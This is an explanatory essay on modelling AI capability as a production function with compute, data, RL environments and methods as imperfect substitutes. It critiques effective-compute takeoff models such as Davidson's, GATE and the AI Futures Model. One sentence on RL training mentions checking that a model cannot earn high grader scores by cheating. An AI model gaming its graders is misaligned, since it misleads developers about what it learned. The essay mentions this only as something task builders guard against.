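# AI capability as a production function with several inputs that substitute imperfectly

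## What is a production function for AI capability, and what are its inputs?

In economics, a production function gives the most output a producer can get from given amounts of inputs. A bakery's production function, for example, relates flour, ovens and hours of work to the number of loaves it can make. A production function for AI capability relates the computing power, data and human work that went into training a model to a measure of how capable the model is. Many forecasts of AI progress merge those inputs into one number, effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by a factor for how efficiently software uses it. Keeping the inputs separate lets us ask how much capability the extra amount adds if one input grows much faster than the others, a question that the single number obscures.

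### How developers build a frontier model

Developers train a frontier model, one near the limit of what current AI can do, in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data, piece by piece. Two numbers describe the size of a pretraining run, the number of parameters n (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens d (the word fragments it trains on). The run takes roughly 6nd arithmetic operations. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) adopts this rule of thumb from earlier work. By this rule, pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations.

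Pretraining uses compute and text. Developers can get more compute as long as someone pays for chips and power, but more text is harder to get. The blogger willdepue estimates in *A Stargate for Data* that there are about 300 trillion tokens of useful public human text, and calls the internet a one-time subsidy to AI.

The second stage, reinforcement-learning (RL) training, needs a different kind of material. Barber and Denain describe the process in a January 2026 newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, for which they gathered answers from 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers. The model attempts a task several times, a grader, usually automatic, scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to favour whatever scored well. This happens inside an RL environment, which determines what the model can do and what effects its actions have. One such environment is a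 copy of a spreadsheet program. A task in it might ask for a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution.

RL training uses compute, as pretraining does, but it also needs environments, tasks and graders, which take skilled labour to make. Someone with knowledge of the field writes the task, and someone checks that the model can't earn a high score by cheating. Experts also supply demonstrations, which developers use to train the model directly.

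These inputs depend on one another. Common RL algorithms train a model by comparing its different attempts at the same task. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing, however much compute the developer spends on further attempts. Several people who spoke to Barber and Denain wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2–3% of the time, and a developer might discard a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. A stock of tasks therefore becomes less useful as the model improves. Tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000 each, while the startup Mechanize estimates that developers spend around $2,400 of compute on each one, so a cheap, badly made task can waste more money in compute than it saves on the task's price.

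The remaining input is methods, meaning the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the recipe for mixing data. Methods are hard to quantify, so forecasters usually attribute to "algorithmic progress" whatever improvement the growth in compute doesn't explain. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) argues that much of this improvement comes from better data, and that models of AI progress need separate terms for compute, algorithms and data. Beren bases this on experience in the field and offers no detailed evidence, though Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats the same idea as a real possibility.

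### Marginal products and the elasticity of substitution

A production function with two inputs expresses capability as F(x, y), where x might be compute and y the supply of good tasks. The marginal product of x is the extra capability from a little more x, with y held fixed. The different mixes of x and y that give the same capability form a curve called an isoquant. A developer can move along this curve by replacing some y with enough extra x to keep capability the same. The exchange rate, which is the amount of x needed to replace one small unit of y, equals the marginal product of y divided by the marginal product of x.

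The exchange rate usually gets worse as the developer goes on. With tasks plentiful and compute scarce, a little more compute replaces a lot of tasks, and once tasks are scarce the reverse holds. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how quickly the rate changes:

σ = d ln(y/x) / d ln(MPx/MPy)

Here MPx and MPy are the marginal products, and the changes are measured along a single isoquant. So σ is the percentage change in the mix of inputs that accompanies a 1% change in the exchange rate. If σ is large, the developer can shift the mix a long way before replacing a unit of one input takes much more of the other. If σ is close to 0, even a small shift sharply raises the amount needed. Inputs with σ below 1 are complements, meaning that a shortage of one increasingly limits output.

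John Hicks introduced the elasticity of substitution, σ, in 1932, and Joan Robinson introduced it independently in 1933, according to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*. Both had two inputs in mind. For three or more, economists have several competing definitions. Two of the best known are the Allen and Morishima elasticities, and the same pair of inputs can be complements under one and substitutes under the other. AI training has more than two inputs, so a value of σ means little unless we know which pair it describes and what happened to the other inputs.

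### The CES function and its three cases

In general σ can differ from one mix of inputs to another. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function keeps it the same everywhere:

F = (a·x^ρ + (1−a)·y^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The weight a lies between 0 and 1 and sets the relative importance of the two inputs. *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (Biddle, 2020) traces the function's arrival in economics to a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow. Some textbooks write ρ with the opposite sign, so it helps to check the sign before copying a formula.

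F has three special cases. When σ is infinite, ρ equals 1 and F is a weighted sum, so the inputs are perfect substitutes. When σ is 1, ρ equals 0 and the formula is undefined, but its limit is the Cobb–Douglas function x^a·y^(1−a). As σ falls to 0, ρ goes to minus infinity and F approaches the smaller of x and y, which is the Leontief function, where the inputs work only in fixed proportions.

If both inputs equal 1 and have equal weights, output is 1 whatever σ is. If x then rises to 10 while y stays at 1, the increase in output depends heavily on σ.

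| σ | Function with equal weights | Output at x = 10, y = 1 | Amount of x that replaces one small unit of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity | (x + y)/2 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | √(xy) | 3.16 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2xy/(x + y) | 1.82 | 100 |
| 0 (Leontief) | min(x, y) | 1 | No amount is enough |

If y had also risen to 10, output would be 10 in every row, so the rows differ only in how much output is lost when one input lags behind. The last column follows from the definition of σ, which makes the exchange rate (x/y)^(1/σ) when the weights are equal. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold gap between the inputs produces a hundredfold gap between their marginal products. Raising x further adds little, because output at σ = 0.5 stays below 2 while y is 1.

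*The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025), a research agenda, argues that data should have its own place in production functions, but leaves open whether the right form is Cobb–Douglas, CES or something else. Estimating the form directly would require firm-level records of training datasets, model performance and revenue, and no such records are public. However, researchers have run enough controlled experiments to show which form fits pretraining alone.

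### Capability has no natural unit, and σ does not need one

The best-known result of those experiments is the Chinchilla scaling law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022. It predicts a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, from its size and its training data:

loss = L₀ + A/n^α + B/d^β

L₀ is the error that scaling can't remove, and the other two terms shrink as parameters and tokens increase. Hao and Merrill treat this law as a production function. They define a model's quality as 1 divided by the part of the loss above L₀, then calculate σ, the elasticity of substitution between parameters and tokens. If the two exponents share the same value α, σ equals 1/(1+α). Using the average of Hoffmann's two exponents, about 0.31, they get σ ≈ 0.76, which makes model size and training text complements.

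Defining quality as the inverse of the loss, rather than its logarithm or an exam score, makes no difference to σ. Suppose one researcher scores capability as F and another as g(F), where g is any smooth function that keeps models in the same order. By the chain rule, switching from F to g(F) multiplies both marginal products by g′(F), which cancels in their ratio. The isoquants are the same curves with new labels. In Hao and Merrill's derivation, the term for the level of quality appears in both marginal products and cancels in the same way.

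Growth rates, however, depend on how capability is scored. If parameters and tokens both double, and both exponents are 0.31, Hao and Merrill's quality index rises by about 24%, while the square of that index rises by about 54%. Neither figure is more correct. Returns to scale also depend on the scoring, because HET Website's *Returns to Scale* defines them by whether output rises in proportion, or by more or less, when all inputs rise by the same proportion. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a CES function with an outer exponent of ν/ρ instead of 1/ρ, so ν sets the returns to scale without changing the elasticity of substitution, σ.

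The choice of scale matters more for AI than for bakeries, because everyone agrees on what counts as twice as many loaves, but capability has no comparable unit. Researchers use loss, benchmark scores and the length of the tasks a model can finish, and the same improvement can look large on one measure and small on another. A claim that capability doubles every year, or that training shows diminishing returns, therefore depends partly on the chosen measure. Whether two inputs are complements does not, provided that all the measures rank the models in the same order.

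The 0.76 is the elasticity between parameters and tokens, and it can't be used as the elasticity between compute and data. Compute is about 6nd, so it already depends on the number of tokens, and adding text at a fixed compute budget means training a smaller model.

The scaling law is also not exactly a CES function. Li and colleagues prefer an additive law of this kind because they consider a constant σ a restrictive assumption. They note that the additive form makes every pair of inputs complements by assumption, which is a good reason not to read too much into that result. For pretraining, the departure from CES is tiny. With Hoffmann's actual exponents, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for tokens, σ stays between 0.75 and 0.78 for every mix of the two inputs.

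### Data quantity, quality and coverage

The Chinchilla law counts tokens, as if one were as good as another. That is probably tolerable for comparing runs on the same body of text, but a developer can be short of data in other ways. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) uses a division that it credits to Herbie Bradley:

- **Quantity** is more data of a kind the developer already has, such as additional coding environments at the same level of difficulty.
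- **Quality** is data that teaches the same skills to a higher standard, such as expert-curated, step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems.
- **Coverage** is data on knowledge and skills missing from the dataset, such as how to operate the machines in a factory.

Only quantity fits directly into a production function, because it is already a count. Quality could enter as a multiplier on that count, so that one excellent solution is worth many mediocre ones. Coverage is harder to include. If a model has seen nothing about factory machines, another trillion tokens of encyclopedia articles may teach it very little about them, so the data for each missing skill behaves like a separate input. Consistent with this, willdepue observes that current systems are almost always weak where the web has little to offer and the data is private, expensive or non-existent.

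The number of separate inputs that "data" represents depends on how well models generalise from one skill to others. According to Forethought, generalisation from RL training still seems fairly limited. Better methods could improve it, and developers who lack data in one field could then use data from neighbouring fields instead.

### A second production function, for research

Better methods come from a second production function, whose inputs are research labour, human or AI, and compute for experiments. Researchers develop ideas and test them in experiments, and the output is better algorithms. These algorithms enter the first function as methods and raise the capability that a given amount of training compute and data yields.

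The capability function and the research function are easy to confuse, since compute is an input to both and each has its own σ. In the capability function, σ might describe whether more training compute can make up for a shortage of tasks, while in the research function it describes whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of chips to experiment on. A value for one σ gives no reason to expect the same value for the other.

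For research, even the rough size of σ is in dispute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates it from a few years of data on four AI firms. The estimate is 2.58 when compute is measured directly, which would make researchers and compute highly substitutable, but −0.10 when compute is measured by the number of frontier-scale experiments it can support. A negative σ is impossible for a well-behaved function of two inputs, but the standard error is 0.18, so the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the Leontief case. The paper does not settle on either specification and warns that the underlying data are unreliable. Neither estimate measures whether compute can replace expert demonstrations or RL environments when a developer trains a model.

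## How do takeoff models use a single effective-compute number?

Takeoff models connect the capability function and the research function in a loop, because more capable AI does more of the research that finds better algorithms. To simulate the loop, a modeller needs a rule that converts training inputs into the share of work AI can do. The best-known models use effective compute as the only training input in that rule. Much of the structure of the later ones comes from a single report.

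### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson wrote that report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, in 2023 for the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson wanted to know how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. A cognitive task here means any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. In the longer *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson weights each task by the money people earned doing it in 2020. AI counts as able to perform a task if organisations would find the necessary adjustments profitable and could make them within a year. Automating the task also requires enough computing power to run copies of the AI in place of everyone who does it.

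The central quantity is the effective compute of the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, so multiplying the last two factors gives physical compute. If 2025 software is ten times as efficient as 2020 software, one operation in 2025 counts as ten operations in 2020. Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add, and a forecaster can project each one separately.

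Davidson then assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AI to do all cognitive tasks using 2020 methods, if experts had a few years to experiment with it. The best guess is 10^36 operations, though Davidson calls this figure highly uncertain. In the model, later software progress only reduces the physical compute needed to meet that requirement.

For AI that can perform 20% of tasks the best guess is 10^32, which leaves a gap of four orders of magnitude. Davidson thinks anything from one to eight is plausible, and the evidence is weak:

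- GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which gives about five orders of magnitude.
- A 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points. Stretched a long way, this makes a tenfold larger brain worth about 120 points, which seems enough to cross the gap. A tenfold larger model might need 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude.
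- If 20% of tasks need only training on problems that take seconds, while the rest need training on problems that take months, the gap exceeds five orders of magnitude.
- If companies find it hard to automate only part of a job, AI that manages 20% of tasks may already be close to managing all of them, and the gap is smaller.

The model converts all of this evidence into a quantity of compute, including the point about problems that take months. Someone would have to write and grade those problems, but the model includes only the operations they require.

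The takeoff model also needs a share of tasks for every level of effective compute between the two anchors. If that share rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, each factor of ten between 10^32 and 10^36 adds 20 percentage points, and an AI system trained with 10^34 can do 60% of tasks.

The last step is to estimate how fast developers cross the gap. In a toy calculation that assumes no help from AI, the largest training run grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, and by 0.4 once developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips. At these rates, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about eight years. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks gives 12 years without help from AI and five years with it.

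If AI takes over half of the tasks in AI research, human researchers can move to the other half and spend twice as much time on each task, so output at least doubles. AI may also do far more work on its own half, but how much this helps depends on how well extra work on some tasks makes up for scarce work on others. Davidson uses a CES function with ρ = −0.5, which means an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67. Automating a share x of tasks then multiplies output by at least 1/(1−x) and at most 1/(1−x)³. For half of the tasks, that is between two and eight times, however many AIs are running. Software research also needs physical compute for experiments, which can limit output further.

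Automation also raises investment, because faster economic growth leaves more money for training runs. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, after which the labour and capital going into hardware research grow by about 17% a year and the labour going into software research by 25%. Across many simulation runs with randomly drawn parameters, the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years. Takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

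So the model allows for imperfect substitution between inputs in research and in the wider economy, but not in the capability function, where effective compute alone determines what AI can do. Davidson acknowledges this in a list of limitations, noting that the framework models software and compute "but not data/environments".

### What GATE keeps and changes

*GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, puts a similar rule inside a model of the world economy. It takes over the idea of a requirement for full automation and a gap below it, and it draws the logarithmic straight line explicitly:

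f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · log(C/C₀) / log(T/C₀)

Here f is the share of tasks that AI can do and f₀ is the share at the start of the simulation. C is effective compute, T is the amount needed for all tasks, and C₀ is the level at which further automation begins. Above T, f stays at 1. The gap is the distance from C₀ to T. Davidson's gap starts at 20% of tasks and GATE's starts at f₀, so a gap of four orders of magnitude would cover a slightly different range of tasks in each.

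The larger changes in GATE are economic. An imaginary planner divides the world's output each year between consumption, chips, research and other capital, so investment responds to what AI is worth instead of following a preset path. Expanding chip production quickly is disproportionately more expensive than expanding it slowly. The research function is simpler than Davidson's, because its only input is money.

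*GATE* also makes room for inference compute, which is the compute that goes into running a trained model. A model that works longer on a problem, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, can do things that it otherwise couldn't. GATE converts this into training compute:

C = training compute × ι^(1/m)

The factor ι is how many times more inference compute the model gets for a task, and m is between 1 and 2. With m = 2, a hundredfold increase in inference compute counts as a tenfold increase in training compute, so a training run of 10^30 operations performs like one of 10^31. GATE limits ι because most single techniques studied up to 2023 could trade only one or two orders of magnitude of compute between training and inference.

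Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper, could not tell whether including inference compute changed the results. Greenblatt also objected that GATE does not separate compute for research experiments from compute for training and inference, even though Greenblatt thinks more compute goes to research. The distinction matters because experiments are an input to the research function, while training runs are an input to the capability function.

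GATE's equations don't include data. The GATE paper acknowledges that this could make its automation dates too early if data runs short while compute is plentiful, especially for tasks in the physical world, where data is expensive to gather. It suggests adding data later as a complement to compute. An optional part of the model lets the planner consider that automation might level off before reaching all tasks. A user could treat that as a crude stand-in for a data shortage, but the true path in GATE always ends in full automation.

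### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The first milestone it forecasts is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Davidson had set the compute requirement partly by comparison with the human brain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the new model instead uses a benchmark from the nonprofit evaluator METR. The benchmark measures an AI system's time horizon, the length of coding task, in hours of skilled human work, that the system can complete with a given reliability. The forecasters choose a time horizon that would amount to an Automated Coder, extend the trend to that horizon, and read off the corresponding effective compute.

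The research function in this model has more parts than Davidson's. It includes coding labour, experiment compute and "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Capability still depends on a single number. The December version implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, guessed that modelling data properly would lengthen timelines a bit, but accounted for this only by adjusting the forecast by judgement after running the model. Partly for that reason, Lifland's personal median for the Automated Coder was mid-2032, while the model with Lifland's own parameters gave late 2030.

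The 2026 revisions mostly changed how the forecasters set the requirement. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) adopted new METR data and a faster trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he requires for an Automated Coder from three years to one, after seeing how good a new model was at coding. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had changed his opinion about the requirement.

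In August, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways of setting the requirement, one based on AI revenue and one on coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers). All three methods gave similar dates. This is mildly reassuring about the dates, but it provides little evidence about effective compute, because a simple version of the uplift method uses neither effective compute nor any other training input. In Kokotajlo's estimates, uplift starts at 2, uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, which gives a date of May 2028.

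The August revision made one change to the capability side, which was to require developers to train a model before they benefit from a software improvement. Earlier versions applied the improvement as soon as researchers found it. The change lowers the chance of a very fast takeoff.

METR later estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had put the chance of that much speedup by November below 4%. They all now expect an AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They reached no firm conclusion about why the model was wrong. AI labour may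 help research more than the research function assumed, or the capability function may have underestimated how fast AI gains research skill as effective compute grows.

### Equal effective compute, equal abilities

In all three models, two AI systems with the same effective compute can do the same tasks, whatever mix of inputs produced them. Suppose one developer trains with 10^28 operations, ordinary methods and a large stock of expert-written tasks. Another trains with 10^27 operations and software ten times as efficient, but has few such tasks. Each system has an effective compute of 10^28, so the models assign both the same share of automated work. If the second system is poor at accounting because nobody built accounting environments for it, the models cannot represent that difference.

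The assumption also fixes how the inputs substitute for one another. Software efficiency and physical compute multiply, so their elasticity of substitution is 1 by construction. Operations within a training run add up, so RL and pretraining operations replace each other at a constant rate, which makes them perfect substitutes. There is no defined rate at which data can replace any other input.

Later work uses the same unit to measure progress far beyond current AI. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that software could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient after AI takes over AI research. It converts this to 6 to 16 years' worth of progress, because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. The conversion is valid only if a tenfold gain from better algorithms is worth as much as a tenfold gain from the recent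 mix of chips, money, data and algorithms.

Using a single number is a reasonable simplification because it keeps the loop between capability and research manageable. *GATE* notes that adding data would require modelling how much of it AI needs, what it costs to collect and how it interacts with automation. Compute is also comparatively easy to measure, while nobody has an equivalent measure for a collection of RL environments. Epoch AI, in an article on compute thresholds written with Google DeepMind staff, notes that developers roughly settle a run's training compute in advance, that others can audit it afterwards, and that it is comparable across organisations.

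The best argument for using a single number is that the inputs used to grow together. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, and according to Epoch AI, more compute reliably meant larger models trained on more data. If data always rises in step with compute, you can work out the amount of data from the compute, so a single number loses no information.

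But for the same reason, we can't infer from the past success of effective compute how well the inputs substitute. Under a CES function, the elasticity of substitution (σ) affects output only once one input falls behind the others. Economists' formal conditions for using such an index are stricter than a good fit to past data.

*GATE* also cites a successful long-range forecast. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain's visual cortex had 1.6 million times the processing power of the computer vision systems of the day. Steady improvement in chips would have closed that gap in about 40 years, and by 2016 computer vision was impressive. This is decent evidence that compute matters a great deal over decades. It is weaker evidence about training inputs, because Moravec was comparing the power needed to run a vision system. One successful forecast also doesn't rule out shortages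 of other inputs along the way.

### A multiplier that depends on the test and the scale

Calculating effective compute requires deciding how many operations with older algorithms are worth one operation with newer algorithms. Thomas Larsen argues that this multiplier is ambiguous. He is criticizing the safety policies of AI companies, several of which use effective compute to decide when to test a model, but most of his argument also applies to forecasts.

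One problem is that the multiplier depends on the test. Letting a model reason step by step, or connecting it to software that helps it act, improves its performance on useful tasks but not its score at predicting text, so the multiplier may be large when measured by tasks even though it is 1 when measured by text prediction. A system could also get better at reasoning and worse at recalling facts, a change that no single multiplier describes.

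The multiplier also depends on scale. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, improve faster with added compute than the older networks called LSTMs. Suppose LSTMs almost stop improving as compute grows. A transformer that is only slightly better might then count as a millionfold gain in effective compute, because an LSTM would need a million times the compute to match it. Larsen uses this example to show that effective compute can grow hugely while capability grows only slightly.

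Scale dependence is a bigger problem for a takeoff model than for a safety policy, because a policy needs the multiplier for a model that exists, while Davidson's forecast applies one all the way up to 10^36 operations. *GATE* acknowledges that an innovation might halve the compute needed by a model with 10^5 parameters and cut it tenfold for one with 10^15. It still considers effective compute useful enough, partly because Anthropic uses it in its safety policy. Larsen quotes Anthropic's definition as an example of the concept's vagueness, because it leaves open which techniques form the baseline, at what scale to compare models, and how to treat improvements made after pretraining. Adoption by companies shows that they find the number convenient for setting thresholds, but doesn't show that it predicts which tasks a model can do.

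Larsen would rather use benchmark scores directly, for instance by running thorough safety tests after every 5% gain on a simple benchmark. Developers could game the benchmark, but Larsen replies that they could game effective compute the same way, since its value depends on a benchmark. Larsen's approach seems right for a safety policy, but a forecaster also needs to know what will raise the scores. The AI Futures Model bases its compute requirement on benchmarks and other measures of performance, but still uses effective compute to project progress.

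### Operations that differ in value

Even with an agreed benchmark, how developers use the operations matters. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model that received further RL training to reason at length. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. The extra training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and Epoch AI believes that the same amount of additional pretraining would have changed almost nothing. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and o1 also used more compute to answer each question. Even so, a simple count of operations can't explain a gain this large.

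Some of the compute behind a model is not part of its own training run. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of a model called BERT for 3% of BERT's training compute. DistilBERT could not exist without BERT, so counting only its own training compute greatly overstates the gain in efficiency. Developers also spend compute on generating synthetic data and on training reward models, which score a model's answers during RL training. Distillation is a smaller problem for forecasts of the most capable systems, because someone has to train the larger model first. *GATE* adds that distillation lowers the cost of existing capabilities more than it adds new ones, and that effective compute doesn't distinguish between these effects.

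A defender of effective compute can answer the o1 example by calling reasoning training a better method. Davidson counts every algorithmic improvement as a rise in software efficiency, so o1 has much more effective compute than GPT-4o, and the assumption still holds. This accounting works for any past model, but it causes a problem for forecasts. Software efficiency in Davidson's model grows with research labour and experiment compute, and it would keep growing at the same pace even if developers ran out of good tasks for RL training. If part of the apparent software efficiency comes from environments and expert work, its future growth depends on their supply, which the model does not track.

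### Inference compute and other gains after training

A model can also become more capable after its initial training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate three sources of such gains. Inference gains come from spending more compute when the model runs. Systems gains come from what people build around the model, such as tools or teams of AI agents, and from training it further for a narrow purpose. Asset gains come from things the developer never had, such as classified data or specialised equipment. They worry that regulation based on examining a model before release may miss what it can do later.

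Goemans and colleagues give examples showing that training compute can be a poor guide to relative ability. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, performed on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used a new method for combining many attempts at a problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They also cite earlier research showing that specialised datasets can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. These are selected cases, and a small model that matches a larger one on some benchmarks may still be much worse at the full range of paid work that takeoff models try to cover.

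Takeoff models do account for inference compute. Davidson tracks how many copies of an AI the available chips can run, and allows that enormous amounts of runtime compute could bring full automation sooner. GATE's multiplier converts inference compute into extra capability. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the view that the base model remains the main constraint on performance, and they want to supplement rules about models rather than replace them. They expect complex systems of tools and agents to gain more from better base models, which would make such systems and base models complements. Training compute would then remain a reasonable first guide to what the best systems can do.

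GATE's exchange rate is harder to defend. It relies on evidence from 2023, before reasoning models appeared, and it applies the same rate to every model. According to Goemans and colleagues, extra inference compute did little for earlier models, and RL training made it effective. If so, two models with equal training compute can gain very different amounts from the same extra inference compute, depending on how much RL training each has had.

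## When can several training inputs be combined into one effective-compute index?

Economists were building single-number indexes long before AI, because they wanted to combine factories, lorries and machine tools into one quantity called capital. Such an index works only if two bundles of inputs with the same index value give the same output when all other inputs are equal. Several conditions guarantee this. Separability concerns the production function, Hicks's condition concerns prices, and a fixed expansion path concerns producers' choices. An effective-compute index needs at least one of them to hold.

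### Separability

Frondel and Schmidt (2008), in *Separability*, credit Masazo Sono and Wassily Leontief with introducing the idea independently, in 1945 and 1947. Suppose capability depends on three inputs, F(x, y, z). Then x and y are separable from z if the exchange rate between them is the same whatever z is. A later encyclopedia entry, *Separability* by Blackorby, Primont and Russell (2018), explains that we can then build an index h(x, y) that doesn't involve z:

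F(x, y, z) = G(h(x, y), z)

The number of chips in a cluster and the number of days it runs can safely be combined into one index, physical compute. A developer who halves the chips and doubles the days still performs the same number of operations, regardless of the quality of the training text.

Pretraining operations and RL operations probably fail the condition, because the rate at which one replaces the other depends on the supply of RL tasks, which is outside the index. One more RL operation might replace many pretraining operations when good tasks are plentiful, but it replaces almost none when the model always or never solves each available task. No formula that combines only the two kinds of compute can therefore be right for every supply of tasks.

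Data quality can cause the same trouble within pretraining. In the notation most papers use, the Chinchilla law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with N and D for parameters and tokens, and E for the loss that scaling can't remove. Suppose better text makes each token worth q ordinary tokens, so that qD replaces D. With Hoffmann's exponents, doubling q then lowers the number of parameters that can replace one token by about 18%. Parameters and tokens are not separable from quality, and an index built from N and D alone goes wrong when quality changes. If better text instead shrank both terms by the same percentage, the exchange rate would stay put and the index would survive.

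The exchange rate may depend on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that, for the compute budget of DeepMind's Gopher, Hoffmann's team found that the optimal model had 40 billion parameters with one body of text and 73 billion with another. But the two figures also come from different fitting methods, so the text may not explain the gap.

Separability leaves two problems. Shumway and Davis (2001) point out in *Does consistent aggregation really matter?* that it gives an index of quantity but not a matching price. A matching price also requires the exchange rate between inputs in the index to stay the same when they all grow in proportion. Davidson's takeoff model projects compute from dollars and operations per dollar, so widening its index to include data or expert labour requires this stronger condition. The second problem is that the formula for h is usually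 unknown, as Diewert (1980) observes in *Aggregation Problems in the Measurement of Capital*. Separability would permit some index of RL and pretraining compute, but the right index need not be their sum.

### Hicks's composite good

John Hicks showed that a group of goods can be treated as one good if their prices always change in the same proportion. Diewert proves a version of this for producers. Suppose an hour of an expert's time always costs fifty times as much as an hour on a chip, even as both prices rise or fall. A developer decides how much to spend on the two together, then divides the money to get the most capability. Because the relative price is fixed, total spending on the two, divided by their general price level, is enough to determine the highest capability the developer can reach with given amounts of the other inputs. This holds even if the best division depends on those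 other inputs, because the developer can adjust it when they change.

Hicks's condition is attractive because it puts no real restriction on the technology. Spending would be a valid index of chips and experts whether they were close substitutes or strict complements.

Unfortunately, the price of compute fell sharply relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. In the wage and chip-rental data for four AI firms in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, a million dollars bought a very different mix of compute and labor at the end of that period than at the start.

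Small departures from constant relative prices are tolerable. Diewert shows that random fluctuations in relative prices mostly affect the constant term of an estimated production function, whereas a lasting shift changes the function itself. Lewbel (1996) weakened the condition further, allowing relative prices to vary as long as the variation is unrelated to the price level of the whole group. I doubt that an index of compute and expert labour meets even this weaker condition, since cheaper chips both lower the group's price level and change relative prices within it. An index of several kinds of chip is more likely to meet it, because their rental prices fall together.

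### A fixed expansion path

An expansion path shows the cheapest mix of inputs for each level of output. If every developer stays on the same path, total spending determines the amount of every input. For example, if developers always spent the $2,400 of compute per RL task that Mechanize estimates, dividing their RL compute spending by $2,400 would give the number of tasks they used.

In the simplest case, the training inputs grow in fixed proportion, which Shumway and Davis list as Leontief's composite commodity theorem. The proportions can also change with scale, as long as they change in the same way for every developer.

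Effective compute relies mainly on this condition, because separability and stable relative prices both look doubtful for the full set of training inputs. It is also the most fragile of the conditions, because it only covers bundles on the path, and a change in relative prices moves the path. Under a CES function, if one input becomes ten times cheaper relative to another, the ratio of the first to the second in the cheapest mix rises by a factor of 10^σ, which is about 5.6 when the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.75.

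### The optimal path in the Chinchilla law

For pretraining we can calculate the path exactly. The developer has a compute budget C = 6ND and wants the lowest loss. Replacing D with C/(6N) leaves one unknown:

L = E + A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

A larger model shrinks the middle term and, because less compute is left for text, enlarges the last one. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

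α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

At this point, 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would reduce the loss by the same amount. They also cost the same, since either one adds 1% to the compute bill, so the developer has no reason to shift the mix. Combining this equation with the budget gives the solution in Hoffmann's original paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

N* = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

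D* = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). Putting N* and D* back into the law gives

L* − E = (1 + α/β)·A·G^(−α)·(C/6)^(−αβ/(α+β))

Everything on the right except C is a constant, so the loss above E depends on compute alone, with exponent −αβ/(α+β). N and D drop out because the developer's choice makes each a function of C. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for particle physicists, gives the same exponent.

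*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, recovered more precise values of Hoffmann's parameters than the original paper gives: E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. With these values, the lowest loss for 6 × 10^23 operations, close to Gopher's compute, comes from training a model with 41 billion parameters on 2.43 trillion tokens. The predicted loss is 1.917, which is 0.224 above E. Each tenfold increase in compute, if divided optimally between parameters and tokens, cuts this gap by 30%.

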